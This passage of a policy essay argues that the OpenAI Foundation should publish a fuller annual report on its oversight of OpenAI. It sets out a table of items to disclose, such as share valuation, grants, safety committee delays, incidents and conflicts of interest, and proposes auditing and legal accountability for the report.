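Even an excellent mission report from the company will be its own account of itself. The Foundation has no equivalent duty under paragraph 17, and at the start of October its home page had programme news but no annual report. Its tax return is public, but the return for 2025 attracted attention only in December 2026, when its figures were eleven months old. California requires most charities with more than $2 million in annual revenue to have their accounts audited and to make them available to the public within nine months. Anyone who wants to know how the Foundation values its shares could start by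 asking for those accounts.

A better report would cover both of the Foundation's jobs and come out by the end of April. The year-end values in the table come from EconoTimes.

| What the report should contain | What outsiders knew in early December 2026 | What an unexplained gap could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares and warrant, how the Foundation calculated it, and any sales | $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in share rights at the end of 2025 | The valuation is hard to defend |
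| Grants approved, paid and refused | About $41 million in grants in 2025; $1 billion reportedly approved in 2026 | Payments are far behind announcements |
| OpenAI's deals with companies in which directors have an interest | Court documents and press reports | No independent person checked the terms |
| Each delay or condition the SSC imposed, and whether managers objected | Two formal requests for delay, without details | The SSC changes little, or the company decides what it may disclose |
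| Serious incidents, with the dates when staff noticed and when the SSC heard | 27 disclosed, out of more than 80 alleged | Warnings still do not reach the Foundation |
| Consents the company asked for, with votes and recusals | Nothing | Dual directors approve whatever the company wants |
| Staff, lawyers and money for oversight | No known oversight staff | The Foundation relies on the company's word |
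| The SSC's contract, its 2024 resolution, the services agreement and the conflict of interest policy | No full texts | The Foundation's rights are narrower than they sound |

The entries on decisions need enough detail for readers to judge the decisions. An invented example might read: "On 4 March the SSC delayed a model for 18 days because tests of its hacking ability were incomplete. Managers objected. The vote was four to one. An outside tester confirmed on 2 April that the new filter worked." An entry like this would not help a hacker, and the public would learn more from it than from the whole record of the SSC's work so far.

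The Foundation will have good reasons to leave some things out of its public reports. It should not publish a security flaw before the company has fixed it, and its lawyers will want it to admit as little as possible while several states are suing OpenAI. It could send the attorneys general a complete report and, in the public version, list each omission with a reason and a date for reconsidering it. An outside auditor should check the figures. Kolter and Christiano should sign the part on oversight because they have no seat on the company's board to protect.

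A single gap in a first report would mean little. It would be more worrying if the same item were missing two years in a row, or if readers first learned of a serious incident from a journalist or a court. A charity that supervises a company of this size and gives away $1 billion will make mistakes every year, so a report that mentions none is probably incomplete.

Once the company lists its shares, shareholders who lose money because of a false statement in its securities filings can sue, a remedy that readers of a mission report mostly lack. The company could repeat the report's main facts about safety oversight in those filings, so that someone outside government could sue if they were untrue.
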